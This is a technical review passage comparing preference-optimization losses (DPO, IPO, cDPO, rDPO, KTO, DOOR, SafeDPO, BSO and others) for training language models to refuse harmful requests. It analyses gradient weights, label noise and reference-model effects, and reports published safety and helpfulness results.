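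With cDPO, the weight becomes negative once the margin passes log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Beyond that point, the update for a decisive pair raises the probability of the harmful answer relative to the refusal. At m = 4, the negative weight is more than four times as large as the positive weight DPO would still give. IPO's weight becomes negative earlier, at its target of m = 0.5, and grows in magnitude as the margin moves further past the target. In practice, this should keep most pairs from getting anywhere near m = 4. IPO also gives the largest weights to pairs with negative margins. A pair at m = −4 gets nine times its starting weight under IPO, compared with about twice under DPO.

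The IPO target can be too low to teach a refusal. With τ = 0.1, the target is reached when the log-probability gap has grown by 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by about 148. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can reach zero IPO loss and still be in the wrong order if the reference model favored the rejected answer strongly enough. Suppose a refusal starts out 1,000 times less probable than the harmful answer. At zero loss it is still about seven times less probable, and training would undo any further improvement. By contrast, the cDPO target with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 3.5 billion.

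rDPO never stops pushing. With ε = 0.1 its weight cannot fall below 0.125, and at m = 4 it is about eight times DPO's. The loss on a single pair has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by widening the gap. The theory of Chowdhury and colleagues rules this out by assuming that the margins are bounded.

There is some evidence that weights that never fade are risky. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that removing the weight, so that every pair counts equally, can make the model's output degenerate. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw something similar with KTO. When they replaced its S-shaped value curve with a straight line, which makes the weight constant, the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. Both results suggest that saturation is useful as well as harmful, though neither tests rDPO, whose constant part is smaller.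 The unhinged loss also has a constant weight in the two-class case, but its good results on noisy images depended on rescaled scores.

SimPO's offset also delays saturation, by moving the DPO curve γ units to the right. Liu and colleagues say that the offset reduces the disproportionately high weight on wrongly ranked pairs, but it does so only relative to correctly ranked pairs. The offset raises both weights, and with γ = 1, a pair at −4 has 21 times the weight of a pair at 4, compared with 55 times without the offset. Meng and colleagues compare γ to the target in IPO. The resemblance is limited, because a pair that reaches γ still has a weight of 1/2, and the weight never becomes negative beyond γ.

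### The shape of FocalPO and KTO

With a = 0.05, the FocalPO weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, where it is 0.71, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a bell-shaped curve that is highest for margins close to zero. A pair at m = −4 gets more weight than one at m = 0, and 36 times as much as one at m = 4. FocalPO at this setting is therefore a mild correction to DPO. When a is small, 1 + a log p is close to pᵃ, so the weight is close to p²ᵃ(1 − p). At a = 0.05, this is the weight of generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.1, which is close to ordinary cross-entropy.

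The weight also changes sign, because the factor 1 + a log p is negative when p is below exp(−1/a). This happens at a margin of about −20 for a = 0.05, which training is unlikely to reach, but at −0.54 for a = 1, only slightly below where every pair starts. A pair that slipped past this margin early in training would be pushed further in the wrong direction, because −pᵃ log p approaches zero as p approaches either 0 or 1, so making a badly ranked pair worse can reduce the loss. The sign change limits how far a user can raise a to strengthen the effect.

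KTO has the same curve as the sigmoid loss, but applies it to each answer separately. Suppose z₀ is zero, the chosen answer has s = −2 and the rejected one has s = −6. Both answers have become less probable, but the margin of the pair is 4, so DPO gives it a weight of only 0.018. KTO gives the chosen answer a weight of 0.105 and the rejected one 0.0025, so it still pushes the chosen answer's probability back up. The chosen answer's weight would also shrink toward zero if its s fell much further. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring very hard answers protects against wrong labels but can also discard difficult answers that the model needs to learn. They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce the second problem.

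The KTO paper recommends a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's because KTO's reference-adjusted rewards are smaller. The difference in starting weights is also a partial explanation, since KTO's weight starts at 0.25 when z₀ is zero and DPO's starts at 0.5.

### How flipped labels change the average update

The weights also show what happens when some labels are wrong. Let m now be the margin in the correct order, with the truly better answer first. If the label is correct, the update pushes in the right direction with weight w(m). If it is flipped, the loss sees a margin of −m and pushes in the wrong direction with weight w(−m). With a share ε of flipped labels, the average push in the right direction is

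(1 − ε) w(m) − ε w(−m).

The next table applies this to ε = 0.1, with cDPO and rDPO set to the correct noise rate. The last two columns give the margin at which the push reaches zero.

| Loss | Average push, 10% flipped | Zero, clean labels | Zero, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) − 0.1 | never | 2.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.8 σ(m)σ(−m) | never | never |
| cDPO | σ(−m) − 0.18 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
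| rDPO | σ(−m) | never | never |
| IPO | 0.8 − 2m | 0.5 | 0.4 |

On average, DPO with randomly flipped labels behaves exactly like cDPO with clean ones, because the noise itself smooths the labels. Using cDPO on noisy labels therefore smooths them twice. The sigmoid loss's weight keeps the shape it has with clean labels and is only a fifth smaller, as the theorem on symmetric losses implies. rDPO exactly recovers the weight that DPO gives with clean labels.

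*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the shift in DPO's target more generally. If a share q of the observed labels favors an answer, the best margin for it is log(q/(1 − q)). If 80% of people prefer the refusal in a pair, its best margin is 1.39 without label noise. Flipping 10% of the labels at random reduces the observed share to 74% and the best margin to 1.05.

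These averages can mislead because a dataset usually contains each pair only once, with a single label. The pushes from correct and flipped labels can cancel only if the model treats similar pairs alike. On any one flipped pair, rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does, as Chowdhury and colleagues note. If the model ranks a flipped pair correctly, with a margin of −4 under the flipped label, the pair's weight is 1.107 under rDPO, 0.982 under DPO, 0.882 under cDPO and 0.018 under the sigmoid loss. The sigmoid loss is by far the safest by this measure, but it gives a correctly labeled pair at the same margin the same tiny weight.

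rDPO also needs more data. In the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, the number of pairs required grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at a noise rate of 10% and 25 at 40%. It needs the noise rate as well, which they tune by cross-validation. The sigmoid loss needs no such estimate.

### Where the comparison with classification fails

In a classifier, p is the probability that the model currently gives to the label, whereas in DPO it reflects only change since the reference model. Cherednichenko and Klypa object that DPO therefore gives the same weight to pairs whose answers are very probable and pairs whose answers are very improbable. An image is also "hard" when the model gives its label little probability, whereas a pair is "hard" when training has moved it the wrong way. SimPO avoids this dependence on the reference model by computing its weight from current probabilities.

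Because of the reference model, even the exact optimum of the DPO loss can favor the wrong answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this for contradictory labels. If a share q of annotators prefers the refusal, the best margin is log(q/(1 − q)), and training multiplies the reference model's odds of refusal by (q/(1 − q))^(1/β). With q = 0.6 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 58. If the reference model made the harmful answer 100 times as probable as the refusal, the harmful answer is still more probable after perfect training, although most annotators preferred the refusal. Meng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice. After DPO training, the chosen answer had a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

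Zhu and colleagues write a pair's margin as a sum over tokens, so the weight depends on answer length, which has no counterpart in image classification, where a label is a single item. If a pair consists of a 20-token refusal and a 400-token harmful answer, and training shifts the log-probability of every token by 0.1 in the right direction, then with β = 0.1 the harmful answer adds 4.0 to the margin and the refusal adds 0.2. The total of 4.2 reduces the pair's weight to 0.015, almost entirely because of the harmful answer. If both answers are 20-token refusals, the same shift per token gives a margin of 0.4 and a weight of 0.40. DPO would then give the pair of refusals 27 times the weight of the pair with the harmful answer, even though the tokens in both pairs have shifted equally.

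The direction of the update also depends on length, because each answer's gradient is a sum over tokens. Meng and colleagues argue that longer answers therefore receive larger updates under DPO and can dominate training. The weight does not reflect this effect, so two pairs with the same weight can change the parameters by very different amounts.

The most serious difference is the number of possible outputs. A classifier's probabilities cover all of its classes, so lowering the probability of every wrong class must raise that of the right one. In a two-class problem, 1 − p is the probability of the other class. For a preference pair, 1 − p is the predicted probability that the rejected answer would win a comparison. It doesn't measure how likely the model is to write either answer. The model can also write a vast number of other texts, almost none of which appear in any pair.

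IPO's target limits the margin between the two answers in a pair, but *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that IPO, like DPO, does not limit how much probability the policy gives to other answers. Its example has three possible answers and data that compare only two of them. If the reference model gave the third answer essentially no probability, the policy can reach the lowest possible loss and still be arbitrarily far from the reference model.

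Nishimori and colleagues prove that symmetric losses lead to a better policy despite flipped labels. This robustness guarantee assumes that every possible pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data. A fixed dataset with one refusal and one harmful answer per prompt is far from meeting that condition.

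## The view that DPO stops reinforcing refusals too early

DPO applies the same weight to both halves of a pair's update, the half that makes the refusal more likely and the half that makes the harmful answer less likely. Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes DPO a poor way to teach refusals, because the weight can shrink to almost nothing while the refusal is still improbable. They propose training the two halves separately. They are right about how the weight behaves, but how much the problem matters in practice depends on β and on how improbable the refusal was at the start.

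### How a falling harmful answer can end training on the refusal

Let C be the lead that the refusal has gained over the harmful answer since the reference model, so C = g(c) − g(r) and m = βC. The weight is then

σ(−βC) = 1 / (1 + e^(βC)) < e^(−βC),

which means that it falls at least exponentially as the lead grows. The lead can grow without any rise in the refusal's probability. Suppose the harmful answer has 200 tokens and training lowers the log-probability of each by 0.1. The harmful answer has then lost 20 nats (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability, a factor of about 2.7). Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.5 for every method except supervised training. At that setting the margin is 10 and the weight is about 0.00005, roughly a ten-thousandth of its starting value. DPO has practically stopped raising the refusal, which may be no more probable than before training, while the probability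 taken from the harmful answer may have gone to other harmful answers.

Early fading requires a large lead. At C = 1, the weight is still 0.38 with β = 0.5 and 0.48 with β = 0.1, compared with 0.5 at the start. It drops to 0.01 only when the lead reaches 9.2 nats with β = 0.5 or 46 nats with β = 0.1. Since long answers move the margin more, early fading should be most common in decisive pairs with long harmful answers, the pairs that most clearly teach a model to refuse.

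Zhao and colleagues also tracked the probability of refusal tokens during training and found that DPO left them less likely than in the original model. Fading weights alone cannot explain this. A weight close to zero can stop the probability from rising, but the weight is never negative, so the refusal half of the update always pushes the probability up. Some other part of training must have pushed it down, such as the updates that lower the probability of harmful answers or the updates for other prompts.

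### The starting gap and β

Suppose the reference model puts the refusal 10 nats below the harmful answer, which makes it about 22,000 times less probable. When training has made the two equally probable, the lead is 10, so the margin is 5 with β = 0.5 but only 1 with β = 0.1. The table gives the weight at that point, along with two other settings.

| β | Starting gap (nats) | Margin when level | Weight when level | Loss when level | Slowdown |
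|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 15 times |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 1.4 times |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.05 times |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 15 times |

The last column compares how long the pair takes to draw level with how long it would take if its weight stayed at 1/2, assuming that the gap widens in proportion to the update. With β = 0.5, the fading weight makes drawing level take 15 times as long, and most pairs in this position would not get there in a normal training run. With β = 0.1, the delay is small. It becomes large again at β = 0.1 if the starting gap is 50 nats, because the margin when the pair draws level is β times the starting gap.

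The setting that Zhao and colleagues chose is therefore unusually favorable to their argument. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a way to weight individual tokens, describes β values around 0.1 as common. In its sweep, DPO's average benchmark performance was best around β = 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that. Lowering β is the simplest remedy for early fading, but it also lets the model drift further from the reference model, and the model breaks down if β is too low. The sweep measured general performance, so the best value for learning refusals could be different.

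Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat the same gap as a flaw in the theory behind DPO. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that prefer the chosen answer more than the reference model did but still give the rejected one more probability. The loss can keep falling as a policy moves through this region. They prove that the weight shrinks as the two answers approach equal probability, and conclude that training can get trapped before the chosen answer becomes the more probable one.

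"Trapped" is too strong for most settings. With β = 0.1 and a 10-nat gap, the weight at the boundary, shown in the table, is still more than half its starting value. The starting weight is 1/2 for every pair, even when the reference model strongly favors the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues also write that the gradient is small for such pairs, but a large gap makes the weight small only later, when the model has closed much of the gap.

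As they acknowledge, RLHF can also leave the rejected answer more likely than the preferred one, because it trades reward against distance from the reference model. With a 10-nat deficit, the best RLHF policy makes the refusal more likely only if raters prefer it in more than 99.3% of comparisons with β = 0.5, or more than 73% with β = 0.1. At this deficit, a high β thus keeps the reference model's ranking unless raters are nearly unanimous. That is reasonable when the reference model is good and the labels are doubtful, but a poor choice when the reference model complies with harmful requests and the labels are clear.

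### How often training corrects a wrong ranking

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* provides the best evidence that these gaps persist in practice. It measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. This measure does not use the reference model. Openly available models trained with DPO or RLHF mostly scored below 60% on common preference datasets. One DPO model, Zephyr 7B, scored 42% on a dataset where perfect optimization would have given 90% to 100%, depending on β.

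The researchers also tracked rankings during DPO training on HH-RLHF, using three models of different sizes. In the run they describe most fully, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had switched to the right one by the time the validation loss was lowest. The loss kept falling mainly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Further training corrected more rankings, but only well after the model had begun to overfit.

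A theorem in the same work explains how the loss can fall so far without correcting the order. If the reference model puts the chosen answer c nats below the rejected one, the ranking becomes correct exactly when the pair's loss falls to −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. In the 10-nat example, the loss has to fall to 0.31 with β = 0.1, and to 0.007 with β = 0.5. The average loss can therefore look low while many pairs are still in the wrong order.

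The experiment shows that wrong rankings persist, but not that fading weights are the reason. Overfitting set in before most of the wrongly ranked pairs had moved far enough, and their weights may still have been substantial then. The result is also compatible with Cherednichenko and Klypa's opposite diagnosis, that DPO over-trains pairs that are already correct. Some of the uncorrected pairs probably should have stayed as they were, since HH-RLHF contains many pairs whose label favors the less safe answer.

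Answer length complicates the measure further. Chosen answers in general preference data tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability. Averaging over tokens raises Zephyr's score from 42% to 54%. In refusal data, length usually favors the chosen answer, because refusals are short. For example, a model might open with a refusal only once in a thousand times, then write the remaining 19 tokens at a probability of 0.8 each. The refusal's log-probability is about −11, while a particular 200-token harmful answer at 0.8 per token is at −45. The model already ranks the pair correctly but still complies almost every time, because the probability of complying is spread over a vast number of wordings.

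A loss that kept changing the model until it ranked every pair correctly could also produce a worse model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* compares ranking accuracy with the win rate, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. The two rose together while the model was close to its starting point, but once it had moved further away, ranking accuracy continued to rise while the win rate fell.

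### Clipping or updating the reference

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "premature satisfaction" for this problem, which may arise because DPO measures progress against a bad reference model. A better reference reduces the problem only slightly. The paper compares three versions of Llama 3 8B as references on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs for general helpfulness. Even the strongest, which had already been trained with SimPO, ranked the chosen answer below the rejected one in about 45% of pairs.

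Their method, HyPO, changes the DPO loss in one place. When the reference model favors the rejected answer, HyPO sets the reference gap to zero, as if the reference model favored neither answer. In the 10-nat example with β = 0.5, the pair starts with a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.5, and still has a weight of 0.5 when the model being trained gives both answers equal probability. Pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly get the same weight as under DPO.

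With all other settings equal, HyPO raised ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%, and a judge preferred its answers to DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons. This is fairly clean evidence that premature fading does some harm, but also that the harm is limited, because about 40% of the pairs were still in the wrong order after Yuan and colleagues removed the effect. They got their larger headline gains by combining HyPO with a stronger reference model and a constant offset. In an ablation on two Llama 3 models, the clipping alone accounted for 4.7 points of the 8.9-point average gain over DPO.

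They warn that HyPO may amplify label noise. When the reference model correctly disagrees with a label, DPO's gradient on that pair shrinks, but HyPO keeps training the policy toward the wrong label. This could weaken refusals when training on a dataset such as HH-RLHF, where some pairs have reversed labels that a safe reference model would disagree with.

Developers can also replace the reference model during training. Each time they copy the current policy into the reference, every margin returns to zero and every weight to 1/2. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* does this between three training stages, with β = 0.1. It started with versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 whose built-in refusals others had removed, so the models had to learn to refuse from the preference data. The gap between safe and unsafe answers jumped each time the reference changed. Compared with ordinary DPO,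 the final models gave harmful answers 13.6 percentage points less often on new kinds of harmful prompts, and attack success across five attacks was 16.5 points lower. Over-refusal stayed close to zero.

These gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from changing the reference, because the method also orders the pairs from easy to hard, both across and within stages. Each stage uses a different third of the data, so most pairs are never trained on again with a restored weight. For later pairs, changing the reference restores weight only to the extent that training on earlier pairs had already increased the later pairs' margins.

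Another remedy uses safety labels to keep the weight of decisive pairs high for longer.

### How DOOR separates the two halves

Zhao and colleagues go further and remove the shared weight. Their loss, DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal), has separate terms for the refusal and the harmful answer. The refusal term is the ordinary cross-entropy used in supervised fine-tuning, −log π(c | x). In some training examples, the refusal comes after the opening words of a harmful answer rather than directly after the prompt. These examples teach the model to break off and refuse even after it has started to comply, a situation that ordinary refusal data never contains.

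The second term comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, who designed it for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. The obvious way to unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which reverses normal training and pushes the text's log-probability down. But the log-probability has no lower limit, so the push never weakens, and the model soon writes gibberish. Negative preference optimization (NPO) takes the DPO loss and deletes the chosen answer:

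L = (2/β) log(1 + (π(r | x) / π₀(r | x))^β).

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2σ(βg(r)), a weight that starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the answer's probability falls further below its value under the reference model. With β = 0.5, an answer whose log-probability has fallen by 10 nats has a weight of 0.013. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simple logistic model, that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but logarithmically under NPO.

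They tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget biographies of fictitious authors without losing its other abilities. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO combined with continued training on the remaining data was the only method that made the model forget them convincingly while keeping it largely useful. Gradient ascent improved briefly and then collapsed.

DOOR thus keeps saturation for the harmful answer, where a downward push that never faded could ruin the model. Unlike in DPO, the harmful answer's log-probability can fall by 20 nats without changing the gradient weight on the refusal.

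W-DOOR adds weights for individual tokens. Some tokens in a refusal, such as "cannot", determine what follows, but many could appear in any answer. W-DOOR gives each refusal token a weight based on an estimated reward, which is high for tokens that a safety-trained model makes much more probable than the reference model does. More of the update then goes to the words that turn an answer into a refusal.

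### Whether DOOR's learning rate is "always 1"

Zhao and colleagues describe DOOR's effective learning rate for the refusal as always 1, in contrast to DPO's shrinking weight. The coefficient of ∇log π(c | x) is always 1, but that gradient itself shrinks as the refusal becomes more probable, as their full gradient formula also implies. The gradient with respect to a single token's score is the usual cross-entropy weight, 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.95 for a refusal token at 0.05 and 0.01 for one at 0.99. The claim resembles the older one that MAE treats every example equally.

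DPO's update contains the same shrinking factor, multiplied by the pair's weight. At a margin of 5, the token with probability 0.05 gets a push of about 0.006 under DPO, before scaling by β, although the model still almost never writes it. Cross-entropy stops reinforcing a refusal once it has become likely, but DPO also stops once the pair has changed enough since the reference model, however unlikely the refusal still is. Avoiding this early stop is an advantage for DOOR, though a narrower one than a constant learning rate would be.

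Cross-entropy also has a drawback, because it raises the probability of one wording at the expense of all others, including other good refusals. The result therefore depends heavily on the quality and variety of the refusals in the data.

### What DOOR achieves against attacks

The largest differences appear when an attacker has already started the answer in a harmful way and the model only has to continue it. On Llama 3 8B, Zhao and colleagues measured these attack success rates:

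| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.547 |
| DPO | 0.210 |
| Supervised training | 0.071 |
| DOOR | 0.055 |
| W-DOOR | 0.034 |

Supervised training on refusals accounts for 0.139 of W-DOOR's 0.176 improvement over DPO. Adding the penalty on harmful answers lowers the rate by only another 0.016. This fits the idea that DPO does too little to raise the probability of the refusal itself, and it suggests that DOOR's penalty matters much less than its supervised training.

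DPO did about as well as supervised training on two other attacks, one that searches for a suffix to add to the prompt and one that searches over whole prompts. If DPO simply left refusals too weak, it should have done worse on these attacks too. Its disadvantage is greatest when the answer already has a harmful opening, the situation that DOOR's altered training examples imitate. In the ablation by Zhao and colleagues, models trained without these examples resisted harmful openings less well. Part of DOOR's advantage on this test therefore comes from its training data rather than from how its loss weights them.

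DOOR and W-DOOR showed better resistance without refusing more often in general. Their refusal rates on XSTest were 0.407 and 0.440, compared with 0.456 for DPO. But the comparison with DPO was made at β = 0.5, where a pair with a starting gap of 10 nats loses 99% of its weight by the time the two answers are equally likely. A run at β = 0.1 with the same training examples would be a much better test of whether this saturation explains DPO's weaker resistance.

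W-DOOR did less well in a test by another team. *Addition by Subtraction* applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google. W-DOOR improved safety modestly, lowering attack success from 41.58% to 35.36%, but clearly reduced helpfulness, raising over-refusal from 2% to 9%. The attacks and the model differ from those in the original experiments, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

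## Using safety labels to set a pair's weight

The weights discussed so far depend only on a pair's margin, so a decisive pair and a same-type pair with the same margin get the same weight. Some datasets also label each answer as safe or unsafe, which identifies the decisive pairs. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels to put every decisive pair in the right order and to keep its weight high for longer.

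### How SafeDPO reorders pairs and shifts the weight

SafeDPO starts from pairs in which the chosen answer is the more helpful one, whether or not it is safe. It then applies three rules:

- If the chosen answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the two swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Every remaining pair has a safe chosen answer. When the rejected answer is unsafe, SafeDPO also subtracts a constant offset D from the margin:

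L = −log σ(m − D).

The gradient weight is then

w(m) = −dL/dm = σ(D − m).

For decisive pairs only, this shifts the DPO weight curve D units to the right, as SimPO's offset does for all pairs. At m = 4, an offset of D = 4 raises the weight from 0.018 to σ(0) = 0.5, the same weight DPO gives an untrained pair.

| Offset | m = 0 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 (DPO) | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
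| D = 4 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.002 |
| D = 10 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.500 |

The offset can at most double the starting weight, because σ never exceeds 1. Its main effect is to keep the weight high later in training. Kim and colleagues use D = 10 and β = 0.1, so the weight of a decisive pair stays above one half until the log-probability gap has widened by 100 nats. This should prevent the early fading that worries Zhao and colleagues.

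Pairs of two safe answers remain in the data with DPO's ordinary weight. Some are pairs of two refusals, and training on these still pushes down the probability of one refusal. With an offset of D = 10, a decisive pair has twice the weight of a safe–safe pair at the start of training and about 55 times the weight when both have a margin of 4.

### What the theory guarantees

Kim and colleagues derive the reordering from the requirement that the model never give an unsafe answer. They assign unsafe answers a reward of minus infinity, so the best policy gives them zero probability. A safe answer then always beats an unsafe one, and comparisons between two unsafe answers no longer matter. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe answers at least some minimum probability for every prompt.

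They also prove that the offset does not change the best policy. For a decisive pair, the loss keeps falling as the unsafe answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of D, so the optimum lies at an infinite margin. Because real training stops long before that, the theorem does not show how safe a model will be after three passes through the data, when the offset could make a difference.

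### Reordering matters more than the offset

The main experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on the same data. Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with several forms of DPO and with Safe RLHF, an older method that trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm, then applies reinforcement learning. Automatic scoring models rated the answers, with helpfulness scaled so that the SFT model scores 0 and DPO trained for helpfulness scores 10.

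| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.5% | 0 |
| DPO, more helpful answer chosen | 37.6% | 10 |
| DPO, less harmful answer chosen | 75.7% | 0.5 |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe chosen answer | 49.8% | 9.1 |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 4.2 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 4.6 |

Training with SafeDPO took about 23 minutes, compared with almost ten hours for Safe RLHF. The five models trained with SafeDPO, which ranged from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, gave harmless answers between 95.5% and 97.9% of the time.

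Most of the safety gain comes from the reordering. SafeDPO was already highly safe with D = 0, and values up to 20 made little difference. In another ablation, Kim and colleagues added an offset of 10 to DPO trained only on pairs with a safe chosen answer, which raised its share of harmless answers from 50.5% to 62.1%. SafeDPO reached 97.2% with the same loss and offset. The training data differed only in the pairs with an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected one, which SafeDPO swaps and the other method discards. The harmful answer in these pairs was the more helpful one, so they probably contain the kind of compliance that the model most needs to unlearn.

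Adding the offset to ordinary DPO produced large gains in one case, although Kim and colleagues call the gains modest. When DPO trained on pairs ordered by harmlessness, an offset of 10 raised the share of harmless answers from 76.8% to 93.9% and helpfulness from 1.0 to 3.4. The decisive pairs should already have been in the right order, so this is fairly good evidence that their weight matters. A likely reason for the larger effect is that this dataset still contained pairs of two unsafe answers, which SafeDPO drops and which reduce the decisive pairs' influence on training.

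Helpfulness fell when the offset was very large (D = 50). Kim and colleagues note that the weight stays near 1 at such offsets, so the update resembles that of the unweighted loss, which Rafailov and colleagues found could ruin a model's output. Kim and colleagues recommend offsets of 0 to 10.

SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF almost disappeared when people judged the answers. Five annotators rated two answers to each of 100 questions and found 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the SFT model. They rated 86.8% of the SFT model's answers as helpful, but only about half of those from the two safety-trained models.

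The disagreement about helpfulness is mostly about how to define it. For a test prompt about how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, Kim and colleagues told annotators to count an answer with practical advice as helpful but harmful, and one that suggests ways to calm down as safe but unhelpful. The dataset's own labels often rate calming answers like this as more helpful, and GPT-4 did the same as a judge. To assess helpfulness separately from safety, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare answers only where both were safe. It preferred SafeDPO's answer to Safe RLHF's in 59.7% of cases. Most of this evidence comes from SafeDPO's developers and a single dataset, although Cherednichenko and Klypa have since independently compared the method with DPO and IPO.

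### Deriving the offset from a penalty

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that SafeDPO's offset follows from subtracting a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer. The best policy's odds of giving one answer over the other are then the product of three factors: the reference model's odds, the odds that people find the first answer more helpful (raised to the power 1/β), and a factor of e^(C/β) in favor of the safe answer if only one is safe.

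BSO trains the model to match this product. It defines a ratio R, which equals e^(C − m) for a decisive pair and e^(−m) for a same-type pair. It then compares R with the odds that people would find the rejected answer more helpful, using a Bregman divergence, a measure of mismatch built from a convex function. Different convex functions give different losses with the same optimum. The logistic function gives the weight R/(1 + R). For a decisive pair, this is σ(C − m), which equals SafeDPO's weight with D = C.

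Nguyen and colleagues prefer a function with the weight

w = (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ)) / 4,

where λ controls how much extra weight decisive pairs get. Unlike SafeDPO's weight, this one has no ceiling. With C = 4 and λ = 0.2, a decisive pair starts with a weight of about 30, compared with 0.98 under SafeDPO. The R^(−λ) term also makes the weight rise again at large margins, so a same-type pair at m = 4 has a weight of 0.56 instead of DPO's 0.018. The loss therefore removes saturation for all pairs, although its stated purpose is to amplify only the decisive ones.

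The best setting in their experiments was C = 30 with λ = 0.2. Taken literally, the formula gives a decisive pair a starting weight of about 10¹⁵ at this setting. They cap the size of each batch's gradient, so training would not necessarily diverge, but a single decisive pair would leave the same-type pairs in its batch with almost no influence. That is hard to reconcile with their view that same-type pairs help to preserve helpfulness.

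On PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, BSO produced safer and more helpful models than SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, though the models were small, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. In a sweep of penalties on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the best penalty gave only slightly more harmless answers than SafeDPO, and penalties of 40 or more made the model less safe and less helpful. Raising λ to 0.6 or 1.0 sharply reduced both safety and helpfulness.

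The penalty inside BSO's loss changes an update's weight rather than its direction. Nguyen and colleagues conclude the same about safety information in general, but BSO also swaps and drops pairs as SafeDPO does, and swapping a pair reverses the update's direction.

### Different offsets for different harms

A single offset can leave a model safe on average but unsafe in a few areas, such as fraud or self-harm. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each category of harm its own safety margin and adjusts it during training. The margin grows while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and shrinks once the model has improved. This adjustment rule follows from treating safety as a separate constraint for each category.

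If the margin enters the loss as SafeDPO's offset does, raising the category's offset from 4 to 8 increases the weight of a pair at m = 4 from 0.5 to 0.98, while lowering the offset to zero reduces the weight to 0.018. Training effort would thus move from the categories the model has mastered to those where it still fails.

In tests on two models against six other preference losses, Cat-DPO improved average helpfulness and harmlessness and narrowed the gap between the safest and least safe categories. The worst categories probably improved, since a gap that narrowed only because the best categories got worse would have lowered average harmlessness. The method needs a category label for each pair and a reliable measure of current failures, which could be difficult to get for rare harms.

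### Separate weights for reasoning and final answers

Safety labels can also apply to parts of a response. Some models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and one part can be harmful while the other is safe. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) found such mismatches in about 15% of the unsafe outputs from models they had trained to reason about safety. Ordinary DPO gives both parts the same weight.

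The method samples several responses to each prompt, and a judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the whole response. Two responses become a pair if their overall scores differ by enough. The method computes separate DPO losses for the reasoning and the final answer, and weights each by its share of their combined difference in harmfulness. If the reasoning scores differ by 1 and the final-answer scores by 4, the losses get weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

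The two parts also saturate separately under the new loss. Suppose the reasoning has reached a margin of 4 while the final answer is still at 0. DPO adds the two margins, so the final answer's weight is only 0.018, while under the new loss it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Long reasoning can therefore no longer saturate the loss before the final answer has changed. When the chosen answer has the safer conclusion but the more harmful reasoning, the formula makes the reasoning's weight negative, which reverses the update for that part.

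Hu and colleagues tested the method on SORRY-Bench prompts, both as written and under 20 kinds of attack. They measured usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Attack success, DPO | Attack success, weighted | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.1% | 3.4% | 41.5% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0% | 0.6% | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.8% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
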